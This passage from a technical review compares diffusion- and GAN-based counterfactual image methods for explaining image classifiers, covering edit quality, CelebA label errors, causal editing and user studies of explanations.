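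DiffEx doesn't need the classifier's gradients, and it scores each attribute it tests. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, make-up, fuller lips and hairbands shifted an age classifier's output toward younger, while facial hair and eyeglasses shifted it toward older. A Balbo beard, which has no sideburns, shifted it further toward older than a full beard did. CelebA has no label for that distinction, so STGAN couldn't have tested it.

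The method also works on scenes with many objects. Adding a tractor or a dirt road to a scene raised a classifier's score for "rural", and removing the caviar from a plate raised the score for "fast food". Adding a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier much more likely to label an animal a dog, perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in its training photographs.

DiffEx can also find effects that appear only when attributes change together, which StylEx's search for single coordinates would miss. In one example, changing the lip colour or the eye make-up alone barely affected the classifier's age prediction, but changing both clearly shifted it towards younger.

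### Whether DiffEx explains more than StylEx

*Explaining in Diffusion* lists more attributes for DiffEx than for StylEx in every domain it compares, including ten versus four for retinal photographs. This is weak evidence that DiffEx finds more of what a classifier uses, because the StylEx lists contain only the attributes its developers published and the two methods explained different classifiers. FLAIR, the retinal classifier in the DiffEx study, was trained on expert descriptions of diseases, which makes it more likely to respond to the names of many diseases.

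Some of DiffEx's retinal attributes, such as glaucoma and cataract, are diagnoses. A request for "glaucoma" can change several visible properties at once, so a high score doesn't show which of them the classifier responded to. StylEx's "exudates" attribute is closer to a single visible sign.

In a user study, thirty-five people looked at original and edited pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes best explained the edit. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with a heat map. But the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, while the StylEx pictures had no label. Participants could often have read the answer from the DiffEx label, so the result is little evidence of the quality of the pictures. It does show a practical advantage of starting from words, since nobody has to work out what a change means before naming it.

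In another study, fifty people rated how well the edits showed the requested attribute and whether they left everything else alone, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings for showing the attribute were 3.66 for faces and 3.39 for birds, and those for leaving the rest alone were 3.20 and 3.16. These ratings are moderate, which matters because the method credits the whole change in the classifier's output to the named attribute. *Explaining in Diffusion* acknowledges that unrequested changes could distort the method's scores, especially in medical images.

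### Confining the edit to part of the picture

Several methods from 2026 use diffusion or closely related models without text prompts. They guide the edit with the classifier's gradients, so they don't work on a black-box classifier. Each produces an edited image but no scores for individual features. However, these methods have become much better at leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also uses the gradients to limit where the image can change. At every step, it selects the pixels to which the classifier's output is most sensitive and allows changes only in and immediately around them. It selects 5% of the pixels when editing a smile and 10% when editing age. The selected area can move during the edit, for example as a mouth changes shape.

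*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at one level and refines the picture up to 15 times. It stops as soon as the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.85, because further refinement would add unnecessary changes. Without early stopping, the average number of facial attributes changed in the smile test rose from 1.22 to 1.42.

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a conflict between keeping the image realistic and changing its predicted class. At each step, the generative model makes the image more natural, while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the target class. *CLEAR* weakens only the part of that push that opposes the generative model, then restores the original pixels outside the editable area.

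The table compares these methods with TIME and DiME on CelebA-HQ. The last two columns give the average number of facial attributes changed.

| Method | Needs gradients | Flip rate, smile | Flip rate, age | Attributes changed, smile | Attributes changed, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | no | 97.1% | 89.9% | 2.97 | 4.19 |
| DiME | yes | 97.0% | 97.0% | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| MaskDiME | yes | 99.4% | 99.6% | 1.41 | 1.82 |
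| FiRe | yes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| CLEAR | yes | 99.6% | 100% | 1.30 | 1.38 |

The difference is larger for street scenes, where MaskDiME flipped every decision while keeping the pictures much closer to the originals than TIME did. MaskDiME is also over 30 times as fast as DiME. In their respective tests, FiRe was about 3 times as fast as MaskDiME, and CLEAR was about 2.5 times as fast. However, FiRe requires a new generative model for each dataset, which took 12 hours to train on four graphics processors for CelebA-HQ. MaskDiME and CLEAR reuse existing models.

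Access to gradients therefore clearly helps, but these results don't show which method explains a classifier best. A mask controls where a picture changes but not what changes there, so an edit to the mouth could add lipstick along with a smile. A small mask also can't reveal a property that covers the whole image, such as the pink tint that affected two of the skin-cancer classifiers.

The choice of area also depends on the gradients. Guo and colleagues warn that on ImageNet, a dataset with many classes of objects, noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place. CLEAR flipped 99.9% of the decisions between sorrel horses and zebras, but for ImageNet it chose the editable area from the 30% of pixels it ranked most relevant, compared with 5% for a smile. Its pictures are identical to the originals outside the final editable area, but Zeng and colleagues note that this is guaranteed because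 those pixels are copied, so it doesn't show that the area was right.

### Diffusion editing for retinal photographs

Medical images are a harder test for a general editor, because a mistake may be obvious only to a specialist. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, trained their own diffusion model on almost 50,000 retinal photographs. Two classifiers, rather than text, guide the model as it adds or removes signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels.

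Ilanchezian and colleagues guided the edit with two classifiers, an ordinary one and one trained on adversarial examples to resist them. Used alone, the ordinary classifier often produced lesions too faint to notice or left the picture almost unchanged. The resistant classifier's gradients produced clear lesions, but it was less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 74% compared with 81% for the ordinary one. The researchers combined the two by limiting how far the resistant classifier's gradient could point away from the ordinary classifier's, and they also penalised differences from the original photograph. The method needs the gradients of both classifiers and returns one changed image, without scores for features.

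To test realism, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to identify the one generated image in sets of three. They were correct 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When the generated image came from an older method that edits pixels using a classifier's gradients but no generative model, the ophthalmologists identified it correctly about 90% of the time.

Realistic lesions could still be medically wrong. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether photographs showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. They were right for 81% of real photographs and 78% of generated ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, this test used only generated photographs that most participants in the first test had taken for real, so the result applies to the method's more realistic pictures.

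The method was less convincing on OCT scans, where experts could identify the generated images more often than by chance. So even a diffusion model trained for one medical specialty can do well on one type of image and less well on another. DiffEx applied a general editor to retinal photographs, but its human raters saw only edits of faces and birds.

### Editing concepts inside the model

Giving the diffusion model separate controls is a compromise between written requests and unnamed changes. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) start with a large pre-trained image model such as CLIP, which turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. They split the embedding into components, using attribute labels if available. Changing one component and decoding the result with a diffusion model ideally changes only one property of the picture.

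To explain a particular classifier, they first fit a linear formula to its outputs. If $z$ is a photograph's embedding, $w$ holds the formula's weights and $v_k$ is the direction of component $k$, the new embedding is

$$z' = z - \frac{2\,w^{\top}z}{w^{\top}v_k}\, v_k$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^{\top}$ gives $w^{\top}z' = -w^{\top}z$, so the formula's output keeps its size and changes sign. If the classifier hardly responds to component $k$, the denominator is close to zero and the required change is very large, so the decoder may not be able to draw the resulting picture properly.

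This method, DiDAE, needs no gradients from the classifier. It produces one edited image per component, which separates the features better than a single edited image does, but it doesn't score the features. If the components are unlabeled, someone has to name them by looking at the images.

Bender and Morik tested DiDAE on a blond-hair classifier trained on photographs in which gender matched the hair label 98% of the time. They counted an edit as successful only if it flipped the prediction of both the classifier and a copy trained from scratch. DiDAE succeeded for 42% of images, compared with 20% for DiME and 92% for SCE, a gradient-based method that Bender and colleagues published in 2025. But DiDAE made about 12 pictures per second, while SCE needed almost a minute per picture. One likely reason DiDAE succeeded less often than SCE is that its edits flip the output of the linear formula,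 which only approximates the classifier.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build labelled concepts into the diffusion model itself. In their method, C-VCE, an inner layer estimates concepts such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy image, and the model uses these estimates to predict the noise. A user can override them, for example by changing "smiling" from 0 to 1. Training requires attribute labels, so C-VCE keeps the main drawback of STGAN. It also uses a classifier's gradients to determine where the image may change, and it returns one changed image without scores.

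On CelebA, C-VCE added a smile that an external classifier recognised in 97.9% of cases. L-DVCE, a gradient-guided diffusion method, reached 99.8%, but it changed the pixels about 45% more and left an artificial glow on the teeth more often.

The more revealing test added beards to women, a combination rare in CelebA. The external classifier detected a beard in 74.8% of L-DVCE's pictures and only 1.3% of C-VCE's. Oueslati and colleagues present C-VCE's low rate as a strength, because the method avoids pictures that contradict its training data, while L-DVCE added facial hair that looked wrong.

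C-VCE adds almost no beards to pictures of women, so someone who used it to study how beards affect women's attractiveness scores would find almost no effect. This is a serious fault in a tool for testing classifiers. L-DVCE would produce an effect, but part of it could come from its artefacts. When the user switches a woman's gender to male, C-VCE also tends to keep long hair and remove make-up because of correlations in CelebA. Its gender edits would therefore include the effect of make-up, as STGAN's may.

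### A larger vocabulary and its price

C-VCE learnt its biases from CelebA, but a general editor also learns from pictures in which properties tend to occur together. When asked to add eyeglasses, for instance, it may also add a few wrinkles, and DiffEx would attribute the wrinkles' effect to the eyeglasses. Park and He could count such associations in CelebA because every photograph has labels, but counting them in a general editor's training data would be much harder.

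A general editor is less likely to pick up the quirks of the classifier's dataset than a translator trained on that dataset. For example, even if nearly all the animals with collars in the dataset are dogs, a general editor has probably learnt from many pictures of cats with collars and can add a collar to a cat without changing the animal. But it is not protected against associations that are common everywhere, such as grey hair with wrinkles.

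DiffEx's larger vocabulary is still limited to what its vision-language model proposes. *Explaining in Diffusion* acknowledges that the list may miss important features in specialised fields. Before Narayanaswamy and colleagues compared their translated photographs, a list of signs of macular edema was unlikely to include a slight brightening of the fovea. CycleGAN revealed this change without a text description. Text-guided editing seems more useful after such a discovery, when researchers have a description to test, provided the editor can draw the change accurately.

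A general editor could also replace STGAN in the Shapley calculation, with a written request instead of the list of attributes to add and remove. None of the methods described here does this, and DiffEx's scores don't divide a prediction among attributes as Shapley values do. The calculation would still depend on which attributes each photograph already has, so an attribute predictor or vision-language model would have to replace the labels. Many coalitions would require several edits to one face, and unrequested changes could accumulate.

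Editing speed also matters. De Mijolla and colleagues used 5,000 samples, each comparing two pictures. At TIME's 45 seconds per picture, 10,000 edits would take more than five days. At DiDAE's speed on faces, they would take about 14 minutes, although DiDAE ran on a much more powerful graphics processor.

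## Does a change in the output come from the named feature or from the editor?

STGAN's edits of the attribute "young" were hardly noticeable for one man in CelebA, but they had a considerable effect on the "attractive" classifier's output. De Mijolla and colleagues conclude that the classifier exploits a real pattern, because they got the same result when they ran the classifier directly on a series of faces with this attribute edited. But STGAN had edited those faces too. If STGAN leaves a faint trace whenever it edits age, and the classifier responds to that trace, this check would give the same result.

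### A change before any edit

Suppose a classifier's output for a portrait is 0.70, and falls to 0.50 after a translator has made the person look older. Ageing seems to have lowered the output by 0.20. Now someone passes the original portrait through the translator with an empty request. The result should be identical to the original, but the classifier's output for it is 0.62. Of the apparent fall of 0.20, 0.08 arises without any edit, which leaves 0.12 for the edit itself. (The numbers are invented.)

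The subtraction assumes that the translator leaves the same traces whether or not it also ages the face. It is therefore fairest to compare the edited picture with the reconstructed one, since both have been through the translator. The formula that de Mijolla and colleagues use allows for this by explaining the classifier's output for the reconstructed picture, here 0.62. The scores then exclude the missing 0.08, which a careful report would state separately.

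Shapley values also give some protection against errors introduced by the editor. Suppose passing any picture through the translator lowers the classifier's output by 0.08, while the two coalitions that need no editing (all the features and none of them) use untouched photographs. In any order of joining, the first feature gets 0.08 too little and the last gets 0.08 too much. Each feature comes first as often as it comes last, so the errors cancel. They don't cancel if the loss depends on the photograph or the attribute. Comparing one edited picture with the original gives no such protection.

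Reconstructing an image can lose a lot of information even when people see no difference. *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) reports that GAN reconstructions of animal faces looked similar to the originals but lacked local details that matter for classification. Diffusion models seem to do better. In a test on small photographs, *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets* (2023) found that a classifier could easily tell StyleGAN3 output from real images but could hardly tell diffusion reconstructions from them. The most relevant check is in *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with Stable Diffusion. A classifier's logits were almost the same for the original and reconstructed images.

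*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) tested three models by repeatedly passing images through them with no change requested. The models were a variational autoencoder, a hierarchical version with several layers of latent codes, and a GAN. On CelebA, the LPIPS distance from the original after one pass was 0.12 for the hierarchical autoencoder and about 0.28 for the other two. After ten passes, it was 0.24 for the hierarchical autoencoder, 0.41 for the plain one and 0.49 for the GAN. The plain autoencoder blurred the faces. The GAN kept them sharp but altered the facial features and the background, so sharpness is a poor guide to whether an editor has preserved a face.

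An editor can also pass this check without editing well. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns its input unchanged scores perfectly both on empty requests and on restoring the original after an edit and its reverse. This matters for STGAN, which may do well on the empty requests it trained on but still leave traces when it has to change something.

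### Other properties that change with the edit

The remaining 0.12 may not be due to age alone, because the translator may also have made the hair grey. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows a real case of such entanglement in an earlier method called ACE. When ACE changed faces from young to old, it added dark patches to some women's chins. Age and beards are correlated among the men in the data, and ACE had applied part of that pattern to women. A score for age would then include the effect of those patches.

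Text prompts don't ensure that an editor changes only the named feature. In tests on CelebA and brain scans described in *Causal-Adapter* (2025), existing text-to-image methods often mixed up unrelated attributes. The paper concludes that prompts alone are inadequate for changing one attribute consistently.

Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, traced another source of entanglement in diffusion editors to the guidance formula, which uses a single weight to exaggerate every attribute in the description. If the description is "old, male, smiling", raising the weight to make the ageing clearer may also broaden the smile and make the face more masculine, even if these attributes are uncorrelated in the training data.

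Xia and colleagues give each group of attributes its own weight:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + \sum_m \omega_m \big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, C_m) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $C_m$ is the description with everything except group $m$ left blank, and $\omega_m$ is the weight for that group. Age can have a high weight while the attributes that should stay the same have low weights. Xia and colleagues report fewer unwanted changes in both natural and medical images. But the diffusion model must take its attributes as separate inputs, and someone has to decide in advance which attributes an edit may affect.

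### Mislabelled photographs

A translator learns what "bald" or "young" means from labels, and CelebA's labels are often wrong. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) asked two people to independently label all 40 attributes in 1,000 CelebA photographs. The two disagreed on eyeglasses in only 3 photographs, but on "young" in 169, brown hair in 284 and "attractive" in 377. They agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 attributes. Those 12 include six of the 13 attributes that STGAN can edit: baldness, eyeglasses, gender, an open mouth, mustaches and beards.

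Even these labels contain many errors. Wu and colleagues checked at least 500 photographs for each value of the 12 attributes. By their standard, 43% of the photographs labelled as bald were mislabelled, compared with 0.4% of those labelled as not bald. About 39% of the people labelled as having a beard had none, although this figure depends partly on whether very short beards count. Only 3% of the photographs labelled as showing eyeglasses were mislabelled.

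Label errors affect the Shapley calculation in two ways. They make what STGAN learns during training less accurate, and they later produce wrong edit requests, because the method derives each request from the labels of two photographs. If a man with a full head of hair is labelled "bald", STGAN may get a request to remove baldness that isn't there. The classifier's response to the edited image then counts towards the score for baldness.

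The two people agreed on the "attractive" label for only 62% of the photographs, while de Mijolla and colleagues' network matched CelebA's labels for 78.7%. The network has therefore probably learnt some habits of the company that labelled CelebA, and its explanation describes those habits, which other people may not share. The company also gave conflicting "attractive" labels to 482 of the 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset.

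### Measuring the edited pictures

Researchers can check an edit with a separate predictor for each attribute, as Xing and colleagues did with chest X-rays. Melistas and colleagues did the same for their three models on CelebA, and the table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Attribute checked | Attribute edited | Autoencoder | Hierarchical autoencoder | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | age | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
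| Gender | gender | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Beard | beard | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Age | gender | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

All three models changed gender reliably, but their edits to age and beards often failed. An explanation based on these edits would underestimate the effect of a beard, because many of the edited pictures would show no beard. The last row covers an attribute that should have stayed the same, and the GAN did worst there too.

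An editor can even change a feature in the opposite direction from the one intended. In one brain scan, the edit was meant to shrink the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The hierarchical autoencoder shrank them, the plain autoencoder left them unchanged, and the GAN enlarged them. An explanation based on the GAN's image could reverse the direction of the effect.

This check can fail because the predictors also make mistakes. Melistas and colleagues list this among the limits of their benchmark, and their predictor for baldness did poorly because few people in the data are bald. If a predictor has learnt to estimate age partly from hair colour, its output will indicate a successful age edit when only the hair has changed. A predictor trained on the same photographs as the translator is likely to confuse the same features.

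### Asking people what changed

Human observers don't depend on the training photographs in this way. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, based a method on human observers and used it to find which attributes cause gender classifiers to make mistakes.

They started with 5,000 faces from StyleGAN2 and had people rate each one for gender, age, skin tone, hair length and other attributes. From the ratings they fitted a linear formula for each attribute, with weights $n_j$ on the numbers in the latent code $z$. Moving $z$ along $n_j$ changes attribute $j$, but it can change the others as well. For example, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They therefore replaced each $n_j$ with a direction $v_j$ at right angles to the weights of all the other attributes. For any other attribute $k$,

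$$n_k^{\top}(z + t\,v_j) = n_k^{\top}z$$

so its predicted value stays the same however far $t$ the edit goes. This removed most of the unwanted change in gender, but it can only prevent changes that the linear formulas capture.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, combining two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. People rated these faces too, and their ratings replaced the values the generator was supposed to produce, so a face intended as a woman counted as a man if it looked like one to the raters. Raters also judged how fake each picture looked. After the researchers removed the fake-looking and ambiguous faces, 5,713 of the 8,000 remained.

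The two rounds produced about 520,000 ratings in around ten hours and, at 1.2 cents per rating, cost roughly $6,200. Checking 1,000 of STGAN's edited portraits in the same way, with eight questions per portrait and five raters per question, would cost about $480.

On matched, edited faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on the two gender classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues had trained, while hair length, facial hair, make-up, age and gender all had an effect. On real portraits of members of parliament from several countries, gender classifiers made the most mistakes on dark-skinned women, which suggests that skin tone contributes to the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the portraits, in which hair length is correlated with skin tone and gender.

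The ratings also make it possible to correct for changes that the editor should not have made. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the classifier's mistakes from all the rated attributes together. Its simplest form is

$$e = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \text{noise}$$

where $e$ is the error on a picture, $x_j$ is the rated value of attribute $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of that attribute with the others held constant. (They used the logistic version, which suits errors between 0 and 1.)

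This correction covers only the attributes the raters were asked about. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard, probably because the long-haired men in the generator's training photographs tend to have one. The raters were asked about facial hair, so the regression could take it into account. But turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add earrings, which the ratings didn't cover. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after collecting the ratings. A gender classifier could have used them as a cue, which would make its accuracy on dark-skinned women look better than it should.

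*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later took the same approach to face recognition. People also judged whether two generated faces showed the same person, and the study collected over 500,000 annotations in all. Changes in pose and expression affected three public recognition models more than changes in age and lighting did.

### Classifiers with a known rule

None of these checks shows whether the final scores are right. Testing that requires knowing what the classifier uses, so De Mijolla and colleagues ran two tests in which they replaced the trained network with a simple rule.

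The first experiment used dSprites, a set of artificial images that each show one white shape and vary only in its shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The classifier was a rule that counted the white pixels in the top half of an image and used the count to assign the image to one of six classes. A correct explanation should therefore credit vertical position and size. The global scores did, and they gave little credit to the other three properties. The scores for a single image also made sense. Its shape was the largest size but sat low enough to leave the top half empty, so the rule put the image in the lowest class. Vertical position got most of the credit, and size got a negative score because a large shape would usually put more white pixels in the top half.

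In the second test, the rule detected whether a handwritten digit contains a closed hole. Digit identity correctly got the highest global score, since 0, 6, 8 and 9 almost always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. Writing style mattered because some people close the top of a 4, and stroke thickness mattered because a thick stroke can fill in a hole.

The autoencoder's number for stroke thickness also controlled the size of the digit's hole, so its score did not measure the effect of thickness alone. The writing-style feature also mixed 7s with 9s. Changing the style of a 7 could add a hole by turning it into a 9, and the explanation would attribute to style an effect of the digit's identity. De Mijolla and colleagues call the resulting error small, and note that the quality of the features limits the quality of the explanations.

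Both tests used explicit features from autoencoders, so they support the scoring module but give no evidence about STGAN. The closest thing to a test of the translator is the open-mouth classifier, where the attribute "mouth slightly open" did receive most of the importance. But that classifier was a trained network, and nobody knows exactly what it used.

A fixed rule would be a stricter test for a translator too. For example, a rule could measure the brightness of a portrait's top corners, which usually contain only background. All 13 of STGAN's attributes should then score zero, except in the occasional photograph where hair reaches a corner. Any other nonzero score would have to come from unwanted changes to the background. This kind of rule takes almost no computation, but it can only reveal errors in the part of the picture it measures.

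### Whether an older face should have grey hair

Ageing turns hair grey, so although grey hair has so far counted as an error in an age edit, leaving the hair brown could also be called wrong. Melistas and colleagues take this view, and show that an editor that does not account for cause and effect can turn a bearded man into a bearded woman, or make a bald man young without giving him hair. They consider such pictures unrealistic.

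The models in their benchmark avoid this by following a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes influence which others. To edit a face, a model first works out everything about the face that its attributes don't determine. It then sets the chosen attribute to its new value, recalculates the attributes that depend on it, and draws the new picture. Changing a man into a woman therefore also removes his beard, but removing his beard doesn't change his gender.

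The two kinds of edit measure different things, as they did when Bjøru and colleagues added make-up. For the portrait in the first example, the output was 0.62 after reconstruction and 0.50 with an older face and grey hair. If the output were 0.55 with an older face and brown hair, the older face would account for a fall of 0.07 and the grey hair for another 0.05. The total fall of 0.12 predicts how the output will change for this person in twenty years, provided their hair turns grey.

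The choice also affects the statistical correction. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn against including attributes that the edited attribute influences, because they can "explain away" its effect. Including hair colour in the regression would reduce the estimated effect of age from 0.12 to 0.07, which is correct if the question is about the face alone but not if it is about the total effect.

Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, studied this problem on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose causal graph researchers can choose. In their version, thicker strokes are also brighter, but brightness does not affect thickness. They edited one property at a time and found the smallest part of a digit that was enough for the classifier to give the same answer. The classifier needed more of the digit when the strokes were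 thin, and also when they were dim. Because thinning the strokes had also dimmed them, Taylor-Melanson and colleagues think the apparent effect of thickness was probably due to brightness. Thickening the strokes at constant brightness would test this directly.

They also calculated Shapley values for the named properties. For a list of properties $a$, they generated digits in $m$ random handwriting styles $z_i$ and averaged the classifier's outputs:

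$$\hat f(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f\big(G(z_i, a)\big)$$

Here each property can change while the others stay fixed, so the measured effect of thickness doesn't include the effect of the brightness it causes. Thickness and slant still affected the classifier most, and brightness affected it less. The two results are compatible because one concerns how much of the digit the classifier needs and the other concerns how its output changes. With $m = 4$, though, each average covers only four handwriting styles.

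Taylor-Melanson and colleagues ran this calculation with two generative models, a variational autoencoder and a GAN. The order of the most important properties was similar, but the sizes of the scores differed. The classifier was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the generative models or the random sampling. Repeating an explanation with a second editor is therefore a useful check, and it needs no labels or known rule. The check can fail if both editors were trained on the same photographs and learnt the same false connection.

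### Using the classifier's own features

All these checks assume that the editor is separate from the classifier and may be faulty. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) objects to using a separate editor at all. A classifier turns each image into a list of internal features and draws its boundary between the classes in the space of those features. An outside encoder and generator represent images with their own features, so the changes they make may have little to do with that boundary.

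Their method, Mirror-CFE, starts from the boundary. Let $z_s$ be the classifier's internal features for an image, and suppose that it chooses the new class over the old one when $w^{\top}z + b$ is positive. Mirror-CFE moves the features straight towards the boundary and out the other side:

$$z_k = z_s - 2k\,\frac{w^{\top}z_s + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

At $k = 0$ the features are unchanged. At $k = \tfrac12$ they lie on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ they are the reflection of the original features across it. With two classes, this reflection turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9. A generator turns the features at each step into a picture, so the user can watch the image change as the features approach and cross the boundary.

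Mirror-CFE still has to train its generator. The classifier's last-layer features lack the detail needed for a sharp photograph, so the generator also takes detail from earlier layers. A heat map limits where it can make changes. On the open-mouth attribute in CelebA-HQ, the classifier gave the intended answer for 94% of Mirror-CFE's pictures and 100% of those from C3LT, an older method with an outside generator. But C3LT didn't always preserve the person's identity.

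The generator can also produce adversarial changes. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that some of the first pictures past the classifier's decision boundary are adversarial, including their blood cell example. They test for this by blurring the pictures slightly and running the classifier again. On the blood cell dataset, 99% of those first pictures kept their new class after blurring, but so did 99% of the pictures made by PGD, a standard adversarial attack. The test therefore did not distinguish explanations from attacks on this dataset.

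The objection is correct that an outside editor can test only the changes it can draw, and the classifier may separate the classes by something that no attribute describes. But this doesn't make the test's results unfaithful. If a picture differs from the original only in eyeglasses, the change in the output shows how the classifier responds to eyeglasses, however the editor represents them internally. It is uncertain whether only the eyeglasses changed, but the same uncertainty applies to Mirror-CFE's pictures.

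Mirror-CFE also needs the classifier's weights and internal features, so it doesn't work on a black-box classifier. In that case, a well-checked outside editor is the practical choice. Mirror-CFE further requires a particular kind of averaging layer that is rare in transformers, the design of many newer networks. A developer who has the weights can use Mirror-CFE to see what changes as an image crosses the decision boundary, and an attribute editor to test each named change separately.

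## Do people understand a classifier better with such images?

An image that accurately reflects how a classifier works doesn't help people understand the classifier if they draw the wrong conclusion from it. Studies with participants can measure whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict the classifier's answers, and whether they can tell which features it uses. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, because someone may like an explanation but misread it, or predict the answers from a clue without knowing which features the classifier uses.

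Many tests of generated images don't measure whether people understand the classifier better. Participants in the StylEx study showed that they could recognise an attribute, and the experts in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* tried to tell generated retinal images from real ones. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that recognising a property such as a smile in a series of pictures is too easy a task to show whether someone has learnt anything about the classifier.

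### Translated X-rays against heat maps

Mertes and colleagues tested GANterfactual's translated chest X-rays on 118 people recruited online, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. Each participant saw one of three types of explanation: the translated X-ray, a heat map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or a map from LIME, which marks the patches of an image that matter most to the classifier. Participants used a slider to gradually change the original X-ray into the translated one or add the map to it.

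Each participant judged 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had misclassified. They first gave their own diagnosis and then predicted the classifier's. People in a pilot study had often assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did, and asking for both diagnoses helped participants distinguish the two. After each prediction, participants learnt the classifier's answer. At the end, they described what they thought the classifier looked for and filled in questionnaires.

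The table shows the advantage of translated X-rays over each type of map as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |
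| Self-efficacy | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The effect on prediction is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with translated X-rays did better than about 93% of those with heat maps. Participants with translated X-rays were also more confident in their predictions, but only in the correct ones. "Self-efficacy" here means how confident participants were that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations in future; the study didn't test whether they could.

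The prediction scores may overstate how well participants understood the classifier, because a translated X-ray reveals the classifier's prediction. The translation changes the X-ray towards the opposite class, so if the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia". A heat map doesn't reveal the prediction in this way, since it highlights similar areas of the lungs for either class. Alqaraawi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about photographs shown without a heat map.

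The descriptions are better evidence of understanding. Participants scored a point for naming cloudiness as the sign of pneumonia and another for naming clarity as the sign of healthy lungs. Those shown heat maps often mentioned organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen and the armpits. But nobody knows exactly what the classifier used. Mertes and colleagues treated cloudiness as the right answer because the dataset's label for these X-rays was "lung opacity".

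The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the translated X-rays helped or how much the heat maps misled people. It also covered only one task and one classifier. Mertes and colleagues think the advantage of the translated X-rays depends partly on the task, because heat maps convey textures such as cloudiness poorly. The exaggerated changes suited lay people but might not suit experts, who may need to see images close to the decision boundary.

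### A test with a known answer

Sixt and colleagues created Two4Two, a set of artificial pictures of two block animals called Peeky and Stretchy, so that they could mark participants' answers. Peeky has one pair of legs set inwards, and Stretchy has that pair set outwards. When the legs are in between, colour helps to tell the animals apart, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape also varies with leg position but adds no information about the class. Background colour and posture vary independently of the class.

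The researchers could change one property without altering the others, so they could measure how much their classifier relied on each. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its decisions, the colour 7.1% and the block shape 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. They therefore counted legs, colour and block shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

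The counterfactual images came from an invertible neural network, which can run backwards to recover its input exactly. The network turns a picture $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$, and its output is $f(x) = w^{\top}z + b$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the features and running the network backwards gives a new picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The output for this picture is higher by $\alpha\, w^{\top}w$, so the step size $\alpha$ controls the change. The classifier generates its own counterfactual images without a separate editor.

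A second group of participants saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures instead of generated images. The grid's five columns ranged from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. A third group saw automatically discovered concepts, shown as highlighted regions in example pictures. Of the 240 people who completed the study, 192 remained after the researchers excluded those whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. Participants marked each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would get 50% right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

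| Property | Correct answer | Counterfactual images | Grid of examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | relevant | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | relevant | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | relevant | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | irrelevant | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | irrelevant | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

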